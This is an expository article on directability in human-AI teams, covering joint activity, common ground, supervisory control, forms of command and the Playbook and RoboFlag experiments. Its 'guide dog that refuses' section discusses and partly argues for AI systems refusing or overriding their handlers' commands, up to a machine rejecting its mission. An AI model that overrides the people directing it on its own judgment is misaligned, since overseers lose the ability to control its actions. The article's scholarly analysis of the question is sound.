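# Directability in human-AI teams: how people and machines direct one another, from commands to cues

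## What people and machines need in order to work on one task together

Human-AI teaming is a field of research and engineering that studies groups in which people and AI systems work on the same task, from one doctor consulting diagnostic software to an aircrew flying with a software navigator. Members of any such group have to influence one another. The field uses the term "directability" for the ability to direct what another member does and to take direction in turn. This ability is of little use by itself because it depends on what the members know about each other, what they expect of each other, and whether they intend to work together.

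*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) describes a simulated humanoid robot and a remote human operator who had to work together to pick up a hose from a table, because neither could do it alone. Johnson and colleagues built the control system for a robotics competition and recorded which of the two could do what. The robot could not recognise a hose, but the operator could spot it easily in the video. Signals between them took at least half a second, too long for the operator to help a two-legged machine keep its balance, so the robot had to balance by itself. Either of them could position the hand for the grasp, but neither did it reliably. Once the fingers closed, only the operator could tell whether they held anything, and only from a viewpoint that the engineers had to construct, because the hand hid the hose.

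### Joint activity

When people and machines work on one task together, they are engaged in joint activity, an extended set of actions by parties who coordinate because what each does depends on what the others do. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) took the idea from the psychologist Herbert Clark's account of conversation and applied it to relay races, road traffic and football coaching. To count as joint activity, the parties must intend to work together and their work must be interdependent. Two researchers who each write half a paper and then join the halves have worked in parallel rather than jointly, as have two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms.

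Joint activity needs an agreement, usually unspoken, that Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. It commits each party to take part and to accept some inconvenience in order to coordinate. In their example, Alice and Bob drive home from a party in convoy, with Bob following because only Alice knows the way. Alice has to drive more slowly than she would like and pass up a complicated short cut, and either of them must tell the other before leaving the convoy. If a friend arranged the convoy and Bob never heard Alice agree to it, he may decide that she is lost when she turns down several side streets, and drop out while she circles back to look for him.

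The parties also have to be predictable to one another, so that each can forecast roughly what the others will do, how long it will take and how hard it will be. Shared routines help, partly because they make silence informative. If a colleague always reacts to a certain fault and has not reacted, the fault is probably absent. The parties must also be able to redirect each other as conditions change, which is called mutual directability. This can happen without words, as when Bob falls behind at a traffic light and Alice slows down in response.

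The last requirement is common ground. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defines it as everything that the members of a group know, believe, perceive or assume, and also believe they have in common. If Ken and Maggy are to meet at the British Museum at noon, each must expect to be there, believe that they both expect it, and believe that they both hold that belief. Common ground lets people be brief. Klein and colleagues describe a brain operation in which the patient's heart rate fell and a junior anaesthetist corrected it slightly too far. His senior came back into the room, glanced at the monitors and remarked on the fast pulse. The junior replied in a few words that fast was better than slow. The senior could tell from this what had happened because both knew which error was more dangerous in that operation.

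Working on a task together requires coordination as well as shared facts. Two pianists playing a duet must settle on the same piece and adjust to each other's tempo and loudness as they play. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) call the first coordination of content and the second coordination of process.

*Reconsidering Common Ground* (Koschmann and LeBaron, 2003) reports difficulties in applying Clark's theory to a recorded abdominal operation and suggests that researchers describe joint activity without it. Clark himself argues that a chatbot has no biography to draw on and belongs to no community except that of the speakers of its language, so people who talk to one act on the pretence that it is a real partner of an odd kind. The point about biography seems too strong for assistants that keep a record of earlier sessions with the same user, since Clark bases personal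 common ground on events that the parties went through together. Johnson and colleagues set designers a more modest target, which is that the parties need to have in common only what their reliance on each other requires. The operator and the robot have to agree on where the hose is, but they can differ about nearly everything else.

### Capacity, dependence and interdependence

Johnson and colleagues begin their account of how parties rely on each other with capacity, which means all the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that a person or machine must itself have to do an activity competently alone. A robot that fetches a can of soda must be able to plan a path to the refrigerator, open the door and pick the right can, and it needs enough battery charge. If the owner wants the soda within 30 seconds, a slow robot lacks the capacity even if it has every skill.

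A party is dependent when it lacks a capacity its task requires in a given context, and independent when it has that capacity. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships between parties that they rely on to manage dependencies in joint activity. In a complementary relationship, each side contributes something the other can use. For example, a cargo car cannot move without an engine, and the engine cannot deliver cargo without the car.

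Their example of a blind person with a guide dog is the most instructive for the subject of direction. The dog supplies the sight the person lacks, but the person now needs some way to control where the dog leads. This need for directability exists only because the dog has taken on the job. Similarly, whenever a person hands work to a machine, the person takes on the task of steering the machine.

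Some dependencies are hard, meaning the activity cannot proceed unless someone meets them. Two were hard in this task, because the robot could not recognise the hose and the operator could not balance the robot. Other dependencies are soft. If nobody meets them, the parties can carry on but will do the job less well, less quickly or less safely. Placing the robot's hand was a soft dependency, since either party could try and each could improve on the other's attempt. Everyday examples of soft dependencies from Johnson and colleagues include "I'm running late", "Watch your step", "It has started to rain" and an offer to collect someone's prescription on the way past the drug store.

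| | Hard dependence | Soft dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Why the parties cooperate | One of them lacks a capacity that the task requires | Working jointly would improve the result |
| In the hose task | Recognising the hose; keeping the robot upright | Positioning the hand for the grasp |
| In everyday life | A cargo car that needs an engine | "Watch your step" |
| If nobody meets it | The activity stops | The activity goes on, with more risk or waste |

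Johnson and colleagues suspect that how a team handles soft dependencies separates great teams from good ones, though they base this on their own experience and offer no measurements. A team that neglects a hard dependency finds out at once because work stops, but if teammates never warn each other, a long time may pass before anyone notices that something was missing.

### Observability and predictability

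Directability is one of three properties that Johnson and colleagues ask designers to build into both the machine and its interface. The other two are observability and predictability. Observability means that each party makes its relevant state, knowledge and intentions visible to the others and can read theirs. Predictability means that each party acts so that others can reasonably rely on its actions when they plan their own. The two differ mainly in time, since observability concerns the past and present and predictability concerns the future (Johnson and Vera, 2019, *No AI Is an Island*).

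Their household example is the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner. The original model bounced around a room at random. A later one builds a map and plans a route, so its app can show the owner which areas are clean (observability) and how long the job will take (predictability). The owner can also schedule the cleaning (directability). A better screen on the old model would not have achieved this, because a machine that moves at random has no map to display and no finishing time to forecast. The engineers had to change how the robot cleaned before people could work with it.

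Directing a machine well depends on the other two properties, observability and predictability. To give a useful instruction, a person has to know what the machine is doing now, what it will do if left alone, and how it will respond. Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot from the roboticist Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could steer around obstacles but could not reliably tell which ones it could drive over. When unsure, it sent the operator a picture with a yes-or-no question, and if no answer came in time, it decided for itself. For the answer to change the robot's course, the operator had to be able to see the obstacle, and the robot had to ask before it drove on, consistently enough for the operator to count on it.

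These supports were missing in a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen (2007), which Johnson and colleagues discuss. A team of scientists sent commands to a robot in a desert but could not watch it carry them out. They had trouble working out what had gone wrong and were unsure why the robot had made certain decisions.

The same holds when the machine does the directing. A phone can tell a driver where to turn only because it has the driver's location. Johnson and colleagues warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little, and they advise designers to provide just enough of each property to support the relationships the team needs.

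### Supervisory control, the older model

Long before anyone described machines as teammates, engineers used a simpler model called supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to machines, monitors them and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a US National Research Council workshop, trace the name to an analogy with a boss and a staff. The boss gives general directives, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report summaries of the results to the boss.

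In the strict sense of supervisory control, the computer runs its own control loop, sensing the world, acting on it and correcting itself, while the person sets the starting conditions and occasionally adjusts them. The broader sense also includes a computer that only condenses data into a display, or expands an operator's command into detailed movements, without feedback of its own. The simplest case in the report is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

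The supervisor plans what the computer should do, instructs it, monitors the result while making small corrections, intervenes if the automation has to be bypassed, and learns something for the next plan. Predictability already mattered in this scheme. Sheridan and Hennessy note that operators who distrust the lower levels of a system may spend much extra time checking them, and beyond some point will prefer to do the task themselves.

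Control in this model runs one way. Sheridan and Hennessy define two subsystems as being at different levels of the hierarchy if control passes between them in only one direction. But the workshop's ideal system would also alert the supervisor to failures and suggest what to do about them. In 1984 these counted as information passing up the hierarchy. Johnson and colleagues regard warnings and suggestions as forms of direction, and by their definition the computer was already directing its supervisor.

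They object that the older model, assigning tasks and then watching, leaves out how people and machines work together. The party better suited to a task may change from one moment to the next, and some tasks, such as placing the robot's hand, go best when both take part.

### What counts as a human-AI team

Definitions of a human-AI team vary in strictness. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) quotes a loose one, which requires only that at least one person and one AI interact interdependently on shared tasks toward the same goal. It also quotes a strict one, which requires members to have unique and complementary capabilities, adapt their roles as they go, share their intentions and trust one another.

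Hughes and Habli then looked at what researchers had studied under that name. They found 54 studies in 53 experimental papers and sorted them by how team members depended on each other, divided roles, shared leadership and communicated. In the largest cluster, with 18 studies, one person received a recommendation from one AI and made the final decision. In the next largest, with 11, three or more members with different roles worked closely together. Smaller clusters included pairs who swapped the ball in a video game. Hughes and Habli estimate that 25 of the studies, or 46%, would be excluded if researchers required unique capabilities and an AI that is more than a tool.

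In the experiments covered by the review, people managed others in 20 studies and advised in 4, while AI systems managed in 2 and advised in 32. The exact figures deserve some caution because one author did all the coding and the search caught only papers with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords, but the imbalance in who managed is too large for these limitations to account for it.

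The loose definition is more useful for studying direction, because software that only gives advice can still change what a person does. But it also puts very different arrangements under one label. To gauge the extent of this problem, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, picked 86 papers for variety from a pool of 419 and read them in full. Based on titles, abstracts and similar surface information, 74 had seemed to be direct evidence about people working with AI, and the other 12 were borderline. After the full reading, 36 of the 74 no longer qualified, while 4 of the 12 borderline papers did.

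Two medical studies of human-AI teaming illustrate the problem. In one, endoscopists reviewed videos of lesions with and without AI support. In the other, doctors and nurses worked in simulated four-person intensive care teams with an AI agent. Only the second can provide evidence about how clinicians coordinate with each other. Papers on both kinds of work use similar terms. Of 27 papers about one person and one AI, 14 described their outcomes in terms such as "teamwork" or "coordination", as did 20 of 23 papers about groups of human peers.

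Only 20 of the 86 papers made clear who could see the AI's output. This matters especially for directability, because who sees a recommendation affects how much pressure there is to follow it. A person can quietly ignore a recommendation that only they see, but ignoring it carries a risk if a manager can see it too.

Shi and colleagues chose their papers to expose such differences, so their counts do not estimate how common each arrangement is in the field. Their coders also found the job hard. Before a final ruling, one pair agreed on the human arrangement in 9 of 16 papers and another in 7 of 15. Another group of readers might well have moved a different number of papers, though probably still many.

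Under one proposed rule, reviewers should combine results only if the human relationships are comparable, the papers report the process that the claim depends on, and the outcomes concern the same level (person, team or institution). Reviewers could then combine a finding about endoscopists who accept or overrule software with findings about other professionals who receive advice privately and decide alone. The endoscopist finding gives little help in predicting whether a nurse will speak up when the software and the senior doctor agree.

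## What directability means

Researchers use "directability" in a narrow sense and a broad one. In the narrow sense, a machine is directable if people can redirect it. In the broad sense, machines can also direct people, as when an alarm makes a nurse look up.

### From one direction to two

The narrow sense of directability came first. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argue that many systems in high-stakes settings perform adequately only because people make up for machines that neither communicate nor cooperate. They ask designers to build systems from the start so that users can see what a machine is doing and will do next, and can redirect it fluently when they see a need to step in.

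Two years later, in 2004, Klein and colleagues required directability of all parties to joint activity, though their examples were mostly people. Researchers dropped half of this requirement when they turned these ideas into demands on machines. Johnson and colleagues point out that a list of ten challenges for making automation a team player, also from 2004, includes only the demand that software agents accept direction. In *Literature Review of Teamwork Models*, Sycara and Sukthankar (2006) asked what roles agents could fill in mixed teams. According to Johnson and colleagues, role assignment was the only kind of direction the review covered.

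In 2014 Johnson and colleagues made the definition of directability two-way again. Their definition ranges from explicit commands, such as task allocation and role assignment, to guidance, suggestions and salient information "that is anticipated to alter behavior", such as a warning. Johnson and Vera later broadened the wording to "direct or influence" and wrote that directability had received much less attention than observability or predictability. Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), who build software for military human-machine teams, also define directability as something team members do to one another.

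The narrow sense is still in use. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems and tried them in three studies with 409 participants. They started from eight traits of a good partner listed by Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson, who also helped write the two-way definition of 2014. One of these traits is directability, meaning that the partner stays responsive to outside guidance and authority.

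### Two questions that order the forms

Under the broad definition, a direct order and a coloured light on a screen are both forms of direction. It helps to sort them by how much the sender specifies and how free the receiver is to decline.

| Form | What the sender specifies | Freedom to decline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The action | Very little | "Go to that room" |
| Delegation | A task or goal | Little over the task, more over the method | "Find a red block" |
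| Task allocation | Who does which task | Little, unless members negotiate | The robot balances; the operator finds the hose |
| Role assignment | Standing duties and powers | Little while the role lasts | A base commander handles whatever the drones cannot |
| Suggestion | An action or answer | Full | A grammar checker proposes a correction |
| Warning | A present or likely harm | Full, but at a risk | Software alerts a doctor to a dose that looks wrong |
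| Salient cue | A fact, made noticeable | Full, if the receiver notices it | A virtual robot arm turns red when the real arm cannot reach a position |

How exact a direction is and how binding it is vary independently. A suggestion can be as exact as a command, down to the wording of a sentence, and still leave the receiver free to ignore it. A role is binding but leaves most individual actions up to its holder.

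Van Diggelen and colleagues add the work agreement, a form of direction that consists of obligations and prohibitions. It is binding but specifies almost nothing about what to do. For example, a drone might be prohibited from flying above a village but otherwise plan its own route.

Van Diggelen and colleagues also argue that even an order to a machine should often be a "soft directive", which the machine may answer instead of simply obeying. Suppose a commander tells a drone to return to the command post. If its battery is too low, the drone should report this rather than try and fail. If the route would expose it to hostile fire, it should propose an alternative. If it still has a photograph to take under an earlier order, it may need to ask which order comes first. They concede that a soft directive is hard to define precisely. A commander who sends one has to know which replies are acceptable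 in order to tell a useful objection from a fault.

### Control, authority, autonomy and influence

To control something is to determine what it does. A suggestion can direct a team member without determining what that member does, so a team member can be highly directable without being under anyone's control.

Authority is the right to direct, and a person can have that right without the means to use it. In the desert field study by Stubbs and colleagues, the scientists ran the mission but could not exert authority over actions that only the robot could perform. A person can also direct someone without having authority over them. A passenger who shouts "Brake!" will probably get the driver to brake.

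Autonomy is harder to separate from directability because it can mean either what a machine is able to do unaided or what others permit it to do. A machine can gain autonomy in the first sense and remain just as easy to direct. Van Diggelen and colleagues value work agreements for this reason, since the drone that avoids the village can still plan as well as before.

Influence is the broadest of these terms, and it leaves open whether the sender must intend the effect. Klein and colleagues define directability as "deliberate attempts" to modify what partners do. But just before this, they describe one partner running into difficulty and another noticing and adapting, which can happen without any deliberate attempt. They also describe surgical teams in which exposing a piece of anatomy makes the next move obvious to everyone, with hardly a word spoken. If every such effect counted as direction,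 the term would cover anything that one team member can see another do.

Johnson and colleagues' wording suggests a workable limit. Information counts as direction only if someone anticipated that it would change behaviour, though they do not specify who. For machines, it seems reasonable to include the designer, because otherwise a smoke alarm could never direct anyone. Suppose an engineer puts a battery gauge on a robot's screen so that technicians can log its condition, and operators unexpectedly start driving more slowly to save charge. The gauge has influenced the operators without directing them. If the engineer then enlarges the gauge to slow them down, it becomes a salient cue, whether or not the operators know why it grew.

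### A warning nobody heeds and a button nobody can reach

A warning that everyone ignores still counts as direction under Klein and colleagues' definition, because somebody attempted to direct. The 2014 definition concerns an ability, so whether the warning counts depends on why people ignore it. Klein and colleagues borrow Herbert Clark's "joint action ladder", in which a message works only if the receiver attends to it, perceives its content, understands it and acts on it. If the receiver never looked up or misread the signal, the sender failed to direct anyone. If the receiver understood the warning and had a good reason to carry on, the receiver was directable and used the freedom that a warning allows. Both cases look the same in a log that records only whether people acted.

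If a stop button takes two seconds to press, its owner has the authority to stop a one-second event but not the ability, so the button provides no directability over that event. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, lists airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers among the devices that leave no time for human intervention, and concludes that they need very careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. People can still direct such devices, but only beforehand, through their settings and design.

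### The guide dog that refuses

Trainers teach guide dogs to stay at the kerb, even when told to go forward, if a car is approaching that the handler cannot see. This can look like a failure of directability, but Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that AI teammates should sometimes refuse commands in the same way, and recommends a five-step procedure from earlier work with Stone. The machine holds standing goals, such as keeping the handler safe, and works out what the handler currently wants. It then infers the plan behind the instruction and checks that plan against both sets of goals. If it finds a conflict, it mediates, which can mean asking a question, proposing another plan or, if necessary, overriding the command.

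The third step matters because an instruction can be safe even when the plan behind it is not. A guide robot might be able to take the next turn safely but detect that the route ends at a crossing its handler cannot manage. If it proposes a different route at the turn, it will not have to refuse the handler's instruction at the crossing.

Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model the dog's situation mathematically. The handler first proposes an action. Some actions reach the goal, some harm the handler, and the rest do neither. The dog can distinguish all three kinds, but the handler can recognise only those that reach the goal. The dog then chooses whether to obey. The action takes place if it does; otherwise the pair stay where they are. The handler scores +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for coming to harm. The dog scores +1 for refusing a harmful action and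 −1 for refusing a harmless one.

With these scores, the dog's best strategy is to obey unless the action is harmful. If a route to the goal exists and both play well, they reach it in a finite number of steps. The dog does not need a reward for reaching the goal, or even to know what the goal is.

A handler and dog can get stuck in what Hornig and Mirsky call a safety trap, a set of situations in which no available action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another situation in the set. The handler can keep proposing actions forever while the dog correctly refuses the dangerous ones, so the handler stays safe but never reaches the goal. Because the dog earns a point for each danger it blocks, it has no incentive to leave.

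The model assumes that the surroundings never change and that the dog makes no mistakes. Neither assumption holds on a real street, and Hornig and Mirsky acknowledge both limits. The dog also cannot suggest an alternative in the basic game, although they mention allowing this as a possible extension.

Even so, the model helps define directability. The dog takes direction, since it carries out every harmless instruction. It also gives direction, because when it refuses, it tells the handler something about the road that the handler could not know. But a refusal alone is poor direction, because it rules out one action without indicating a better one. Mirsky's mediation step is meant to supply that alternative.

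The comparison with the guide dog supports only modest disobedience. Mirsky grades disobedience by how much autonomy a machine has. A machine with no autonomy cannot intentionally refuse anything, and one that merely supports a person can volunteer a correction. The next levels are illustrated by a dog that ignores an instruction at the kerb and a dog that pulls its handler around an obstacle, briefly taking control. A warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire ranks higher, and a machine that rejects its mission altogether ranks highest. The handler can still choose another route after the dog refuses, but the warehouse robot has overridden the limit that people relied on to direct it, so its disobedience would need a much stronger justification.

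### Do more autonomous machines need more direction?

It is natural to expect that a more capable machine needs less direction. Johnson and Vera argue that more intelligent machines need more collaborative skill, and directability is part of that skill. Applied to directability, the argument has four premises:

1. A more autonomous machine makes more choices between one instruction and the next.
2. Some of these choices affect what people working on the same task can or should do.
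3. Some choices will be wrong for the circumstances, because a person knows something the machine does not or because priorities have changed.
4. Nobody can foresee all such cases and cover them in the original instruction.

People therefore need a way to redirect the machine while it works, and the more it decides alone, the more they need it.

The first premise is true almost by definition. The fourth has become more plausible with AI agents that plan, use software tools and revise their plans as they go. In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that such an agent's course of action takes shape only as it acts, which leaves people unsure what it will start, when it will change course and how they could intervene midway. They add that a person and an agent may share a picture of a situation even though the person has lost any real oversight. Their paper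 is a theoretical commentary with no measurements.

The second premise holds by definition in joint activity, though it fails for machines that work alone. The third premise is the most doubtful. If a machine makes ten times as many choices but a hundredth as many of them are wrong, people will have fewer errors to correct than before. Each error may do more damage, though, because the machine gets further before anyone notices. This supports a weaker conclusion, that people will need to intervene less often but at the level of plans and priorities.

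Johnson and Vera's evidence is indirect. They note that more advanced airliners typically require longer pilot training, and that the US Department of Defense found its investments in autonomy raised operating costs. Both facts suggest that capable machines remain hard to work with, but neither isolates the effect of directability. They also contrasted Tesla, whose semi-autonomous cars were on sale in 2019, with Waymo, which had designed its cars to operate without a driver and had no commercial product. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers without a driver, so that comparison no longer supports their argument.

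### An experiment on raising autonomy

*Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012) tests more directly what happens when designers raise a machine's autonomy and neglect its coordination with people. In the study's computer game, a person and a software agent each moved a figure around nine rooms, looking for coloured blocks to deliver in a set order. The players could not see each other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room.

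Each of 24 students at Delft University of Technology played four versions. In the least autonomous version, the person directed the agent through single actions, such as going to a room or picking up a block. The next version combined some of these actions, so one command sent the agent to a room and through the door. In the third, the person could tell the agent to find or deliver a block of a given colour, and the agent chose where to search. In the most autonomous version, the person told the agent to achieve the goal, and it did the rest by itself.

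The researchers programmed the agent to make no mistakes, so that machine errors could not explain the results. They also deliberately left out nearly all support for coordination. The agent reported only that it had finished a task.

They predicted that more autonomy would make the agent less of a burden to manage but harder to follow, so the team would do best somewhere below maximum autonomy. The first two predictions clearly held. Participants ranked the agent as less demanding with each increase in autonomy, but also as harder to understand and anticipate.

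The evidence on performance is weaker. Average completion times improved and then worsened at the highest level, as predicted, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Johnson and colleagues also report that the most autonomous version was not the fastest for 83% of participants. If all four versions had been equally fast, the expected figure would be 75%. With 24 participants, the difference is about two people.

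The errors are clearer evidence of a coordination problem. Both players wasted time carrying blocks of the same colour almost only in the most autonomous version. The agent also blocked the person's way into a room most often in that version. Players lost ten blocks during the experiment, five of them in the most autonomous version and three in the least autonomous one, but ten is too few to conclude much from.

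When asked which team performed best, 63% of participants chose the version in which they named a colour and the agent worked out how to find it, while 17% chose the most autonomous version. Participants also preferred to play with the colour-naming version again, and this difference was statistically significant. One explained that it was "automatic, but still have control".

The experiment supports only the claim that, in a simple game, autonomy without coordination caused confusion and was unpopular. It cannot show how much of this came from poor directability, because people in the most autonomous version could not see or change what the agent had chosen, and nobody tested these two handicaps separately.

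The robotics competition that Johnson and colleagues describe in their 2014 paper comes closer to separating them, though it had no control group. The team recorded the robot's movements for grasping and lifting a hose and replayed them as an automatic script. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not check its own grasp and the operator had no chance to. The engineers then let the operator step through the script and see each coming action. This was still inadequate because an operator who saw a problem could only abort and write a new script. Finally, they let the operator change, repeat or skip any step.

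In the competition, the team used 50 scripts over five runs, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. On average, the operator paused nine times per run to check progress and made seven corrections. Eight scripts still failed to do their job, and the team recovered from all eight failures. In this task, the operator needed a way to change what the machine was about to do as well as a way to see it.

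### Whether machines should direct people

So far the directing has mostly been from person to machine. Shneiderman rejects the idea that it should be mutual, and names Johnson and colleagues as proponents. He argues that computers should support human activity, reduce workload and raise performance while people stay responsible for the result, and that computers are not teammates or "co-active partners". He expects designers who stop thinking of computers as partners to make better use of what computers do well, such as processing large amounts of sensor data.

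He proposes that designers should usually aim for high levels of both automation and human control, and he objects to the common assumption that more automation must mean less control. As a warning, he cites an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX. That system relied on a single sensor and was missing from the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it. Johnson and colleagues could use the same example, because the pilots lacked both observability and directability.

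Another objection concerns skill. Charles Billings and David Woods, who also co-wrote the 2002 paper on team players, have argued that teams of people and machines will always have difficulties because the two are unequal in their ability to coordinate. Giving direction well requires good timing. Klein and colleagues cite research on aviation accidents in which pilots missed critical steps after air traffic controllers interrupted their checklists to ask for information. If trained people misjudge the moment, a machine that knows less about what its user is doing will probably do so more often. Johnson and Vera favour teaming but concede much of this. In 2019 they complained that machines interrupt without normal social timing, and they rated dogs as better teammates than the most sophisticated technology in use.

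Johnson and colleagues could give two replies, both based on their 2014 paper. First, they call for symmetry in what designers consider, and accept that the partners' capabilities may differ. A designer should ask what the machine could usefully tell the person as well as the reverse, and the answer may be "very little". Second, they advise designers to aim for *sufficient* directability, not the most possible, so a machine that is bad at judging when to interrupt should interrupt rarely.

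A sufficient set of controls may include some that are rarely used, so frequency of use is a poor test of sufficiency. In the competition, the operator used a simple on-screen model for 99% of the commands that positioned the robot's arms. The team also kept a clumsier method, moving each joint separately, and without it they would have failed three of the five runs.

Shneiderman's own examples complicate his case because they include machines that overrule their users. He warns against excessive human control and approves of devices that stop people from making deadly mistakes. Jet engines will not reverse their thrust until a gauge in the landing gear indicates that the plane is on the ground, and self-cleaning ovens keep their doors locked above 600°F. He could fairly answer that engineers made the decision in advance and the lock carries it out, so there is no need to call an oven a teammate.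 That answer is less convincing for a guide robot that has to judge on the spot whether a car will stop at the kerb.

The two-way definition seems to describe accurately what happens. Machines change what people do, and a machine will direct its users even if its designer ignores this effect. It does not follow that machines should have an equal say or that they share responsibility for the outcome, and Shneiderman is right to insist on keeping that responsibility clear. He also believes that the word "teammate" itself leads to worse designs, which is an empirical question. Both sides argue from cases, and settling it would require comparing designs for the same task by engineers who started from one idea or the other.

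## Giving commands to machines

A command is an explicit instruction that the sender expects the receiver to carry out. People can give the same machine commands of very different scope. The operator of a humanoid robot can tell it to bend its elbow by a few degrees, or to pick up a hose and work out the elbow movement itself. A broader command leaves less work for the person, but it also gives the machine more ways to do something nobody wanted, because the machine decides more for itself.

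### Levels of command

At the lowest level, a person commands single movements. Operators of unmanned vehicles often do this by setting waypoints, which are spots on a map where a vehicle should go. The machine needs few abilities of its own, but it does nothing between commands, so one person cannot direct many machines this way at once.

A script is a fixed sequence of movements. A person can write it once and reuse it, but has to foresee the conditions at each step, because the machine will carry out step six even if step five failed.

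A person can command a machine by naming a plan, or "play", and giving whatever details matter that day. The machine fills in the rest. Somebody has to write the plays beforehand, and the people who use them have to learn what each name covers.

A goal describes a result and leaves the method open. It is quick to state, but the person knows little about how the machine will achieve the result. A policy sets limits and priorities in advance, without asking for a particular result, and the machine applies them whenever it has a choice to make.

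| Level | What the person supplies | What it costs the person | What the machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single movement | Every movement | Constant attention | Almost nothing |
| Script | A fixed sequence | Foreseeing what each step will meet | Almost nothing |
| Play | A name and any details that matter | Learning what the names cover | How to fill the gaps |
| Goal | A result | Judging work done by an unknown route | The method |
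| Policy | Limits and priorities, set in advance | Thinking through cases that may never occur | Everything the policy leaves open |

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* lists five ways to hand work to an unmanned military vehicle: goals, plans, policies, prohibitions and stipulations. Prohibitions rule out actions, such as flying through a particular valley, while stipulations are things any plan must include, such as a particular meeting point. A commander can attach either kind to a plan or a goal to limit the machine's freedom without spelling out the whole job.

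Miller requires a machine that receives a goal, plan, prohibition or stipulation to comply if it can and report if it cannot. A machine that receives a policy need only do as well as possible by the policy's values. Since it can always do its best, it may never report to its commander that the policy is working badly.

### How a policy works

Miller and his colleagues built a policy system for a military communications network in which requests competed for limited capacity. A commander writes rules that give each kind of request a number for its importance. A broad rule might give 0.2 to any request for weather information, and a narrower one might give 0.8 to weather information that a reconnaissance team wants sent from a particular satellite to a particular division. Commanders usually list the narrowest rules first, and the system applies the first one that matches. The network's controller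 uses the number to decide which requests to serve, so the commander never has to see the requests themselves.

Because commanders have superiors with their own policies, the system passes each value up the chain of command, and each superior decides in advance how to combine it with their own. In Miller's worked example, the commander nearest to the request rates it 0.9. The next one up rates it 0.5 and has chosen to override subordinates, so the value becomes 0.5. The top commander rates it 0.7 and has chosen to average, so the final value is 0.6, which none of the three gave. This is a sensible way to share out a network's capacity, but it would be a poor way to decide whether a drone may open fire, because permission to fire can't be averaged.

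### Playbook

No single level suits every situation, so Christopher Miller and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman proposed letting the person choose the level each time. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* (2007) argues that this requires the person and the machine to share a model of the work, a hierarchy in which large tasks break into smaller ones. Their design, Playbook, is named after the book of plays a sports team learns.

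Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, explains the idea with the "Hail Mary" of American football, in which players run as far downfield as they can and the quarterback throws one of them a long pass. The name fixes the goal and the rough method. Countless variations qualify as a Hail Mary, but a running play does not, even if it gains as much ground. A captain can call the play without further instructions, or tell four players exactly where to run. The captain can also adapt it into a new play, such as faking the pass and running instead. Calling a play takes a word or a gesture, and each added detail takes more time.

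One Playbook prototype planned missions for unmanned combat aircraft. Miller describes a mission leader who starts by picking "Airfield Denial" from three mission types. The software already defines such a mission as flying in, attacking and leaving, and perhaps suppressing air defences. The leader must then supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, usually by clicking on a map.

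Everything after that is optional. The leader can choose the aircraft or let the software do it. The leader can also expand the "flying in" stage, decide whether the aircraft should travel in formation or dispersed, and plan in detail down to individual flights between locations. At any point the leader can hand the unfinished plan to a planning program, which completes it or reports that no workable plan exists, for instance because the aircraft cannot carry enough fuel to reach the target. As few as five selections could produce a viable plan for several aircraft.

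A play can be this short only because so much is understood without being said. No captain tells the team not to shoot the opposing players, although shooting them might help the pass succeed. Miller calls these unstated rules and priorities the "backplane". He notes that machines already have simple versions of it, such as a drone that flies to a set point by default when it loses its control signal. He wants designers to connect these rules to the plays, so that a play that would run the fuel too low triggers an alert before it starts. But he accepts that the person may misjudge whatever remains unstated and then be surprised by what the machine does.

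### The RoboFlag experiments

The main test of Playbook used RoboFlag, a computer game in which one person directs a team of simulated robots to capture the flag of an equal-sized opposing team. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) report three experiments with this game in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*. Participants directed up to eight robots by setting waypoints, calling plays, or both.

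In the first experiment, the opponent switched unpredictably between attack and defence. The Playbook interface raised the participants' success rate and shortened their missions. In the second experiment, participants did best when they could use both kinds of command, plays and waypoints, as they saw fit, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces. Furukawa, in *Human Cognitive Simulation for Evaluation of Human-Robot Interface*, describes its design, which varied two things. One was the level of the commands:

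- waypoints
- plays for individual robots, such as circling in defence or patrolling the border
- "super-plays", which combined several plays into a strategy of offence, defence or a mixture

The interfaces also differed in how many robots a single command covered. Four made people command either one robot at a time or all of them together. The other four let people choose how many robots to include, and the most flexible of these also offered all three levels of command.

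Participants did better with the flexible interfaces when each side had four robots, but not when each had eight. They also reported more mental workload with eight robots than with four, and more when they had only waypoints than when they could call plays. Plays therefore seem to have saved effort, as intended. The researchers suspected that with eight robots, the effort of choosing among so many options cancelled out the benefit.

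Furukawa, who took part in the study, tested this explanation with a computer model of the operator. He ran the model 1,000 times for each combination of interface and team size, each run covering 60 seconds of play. The model's workload estimates broadly followed the participants' ratings, and the most flexible interface produced a high workload, particularly with eight robots.

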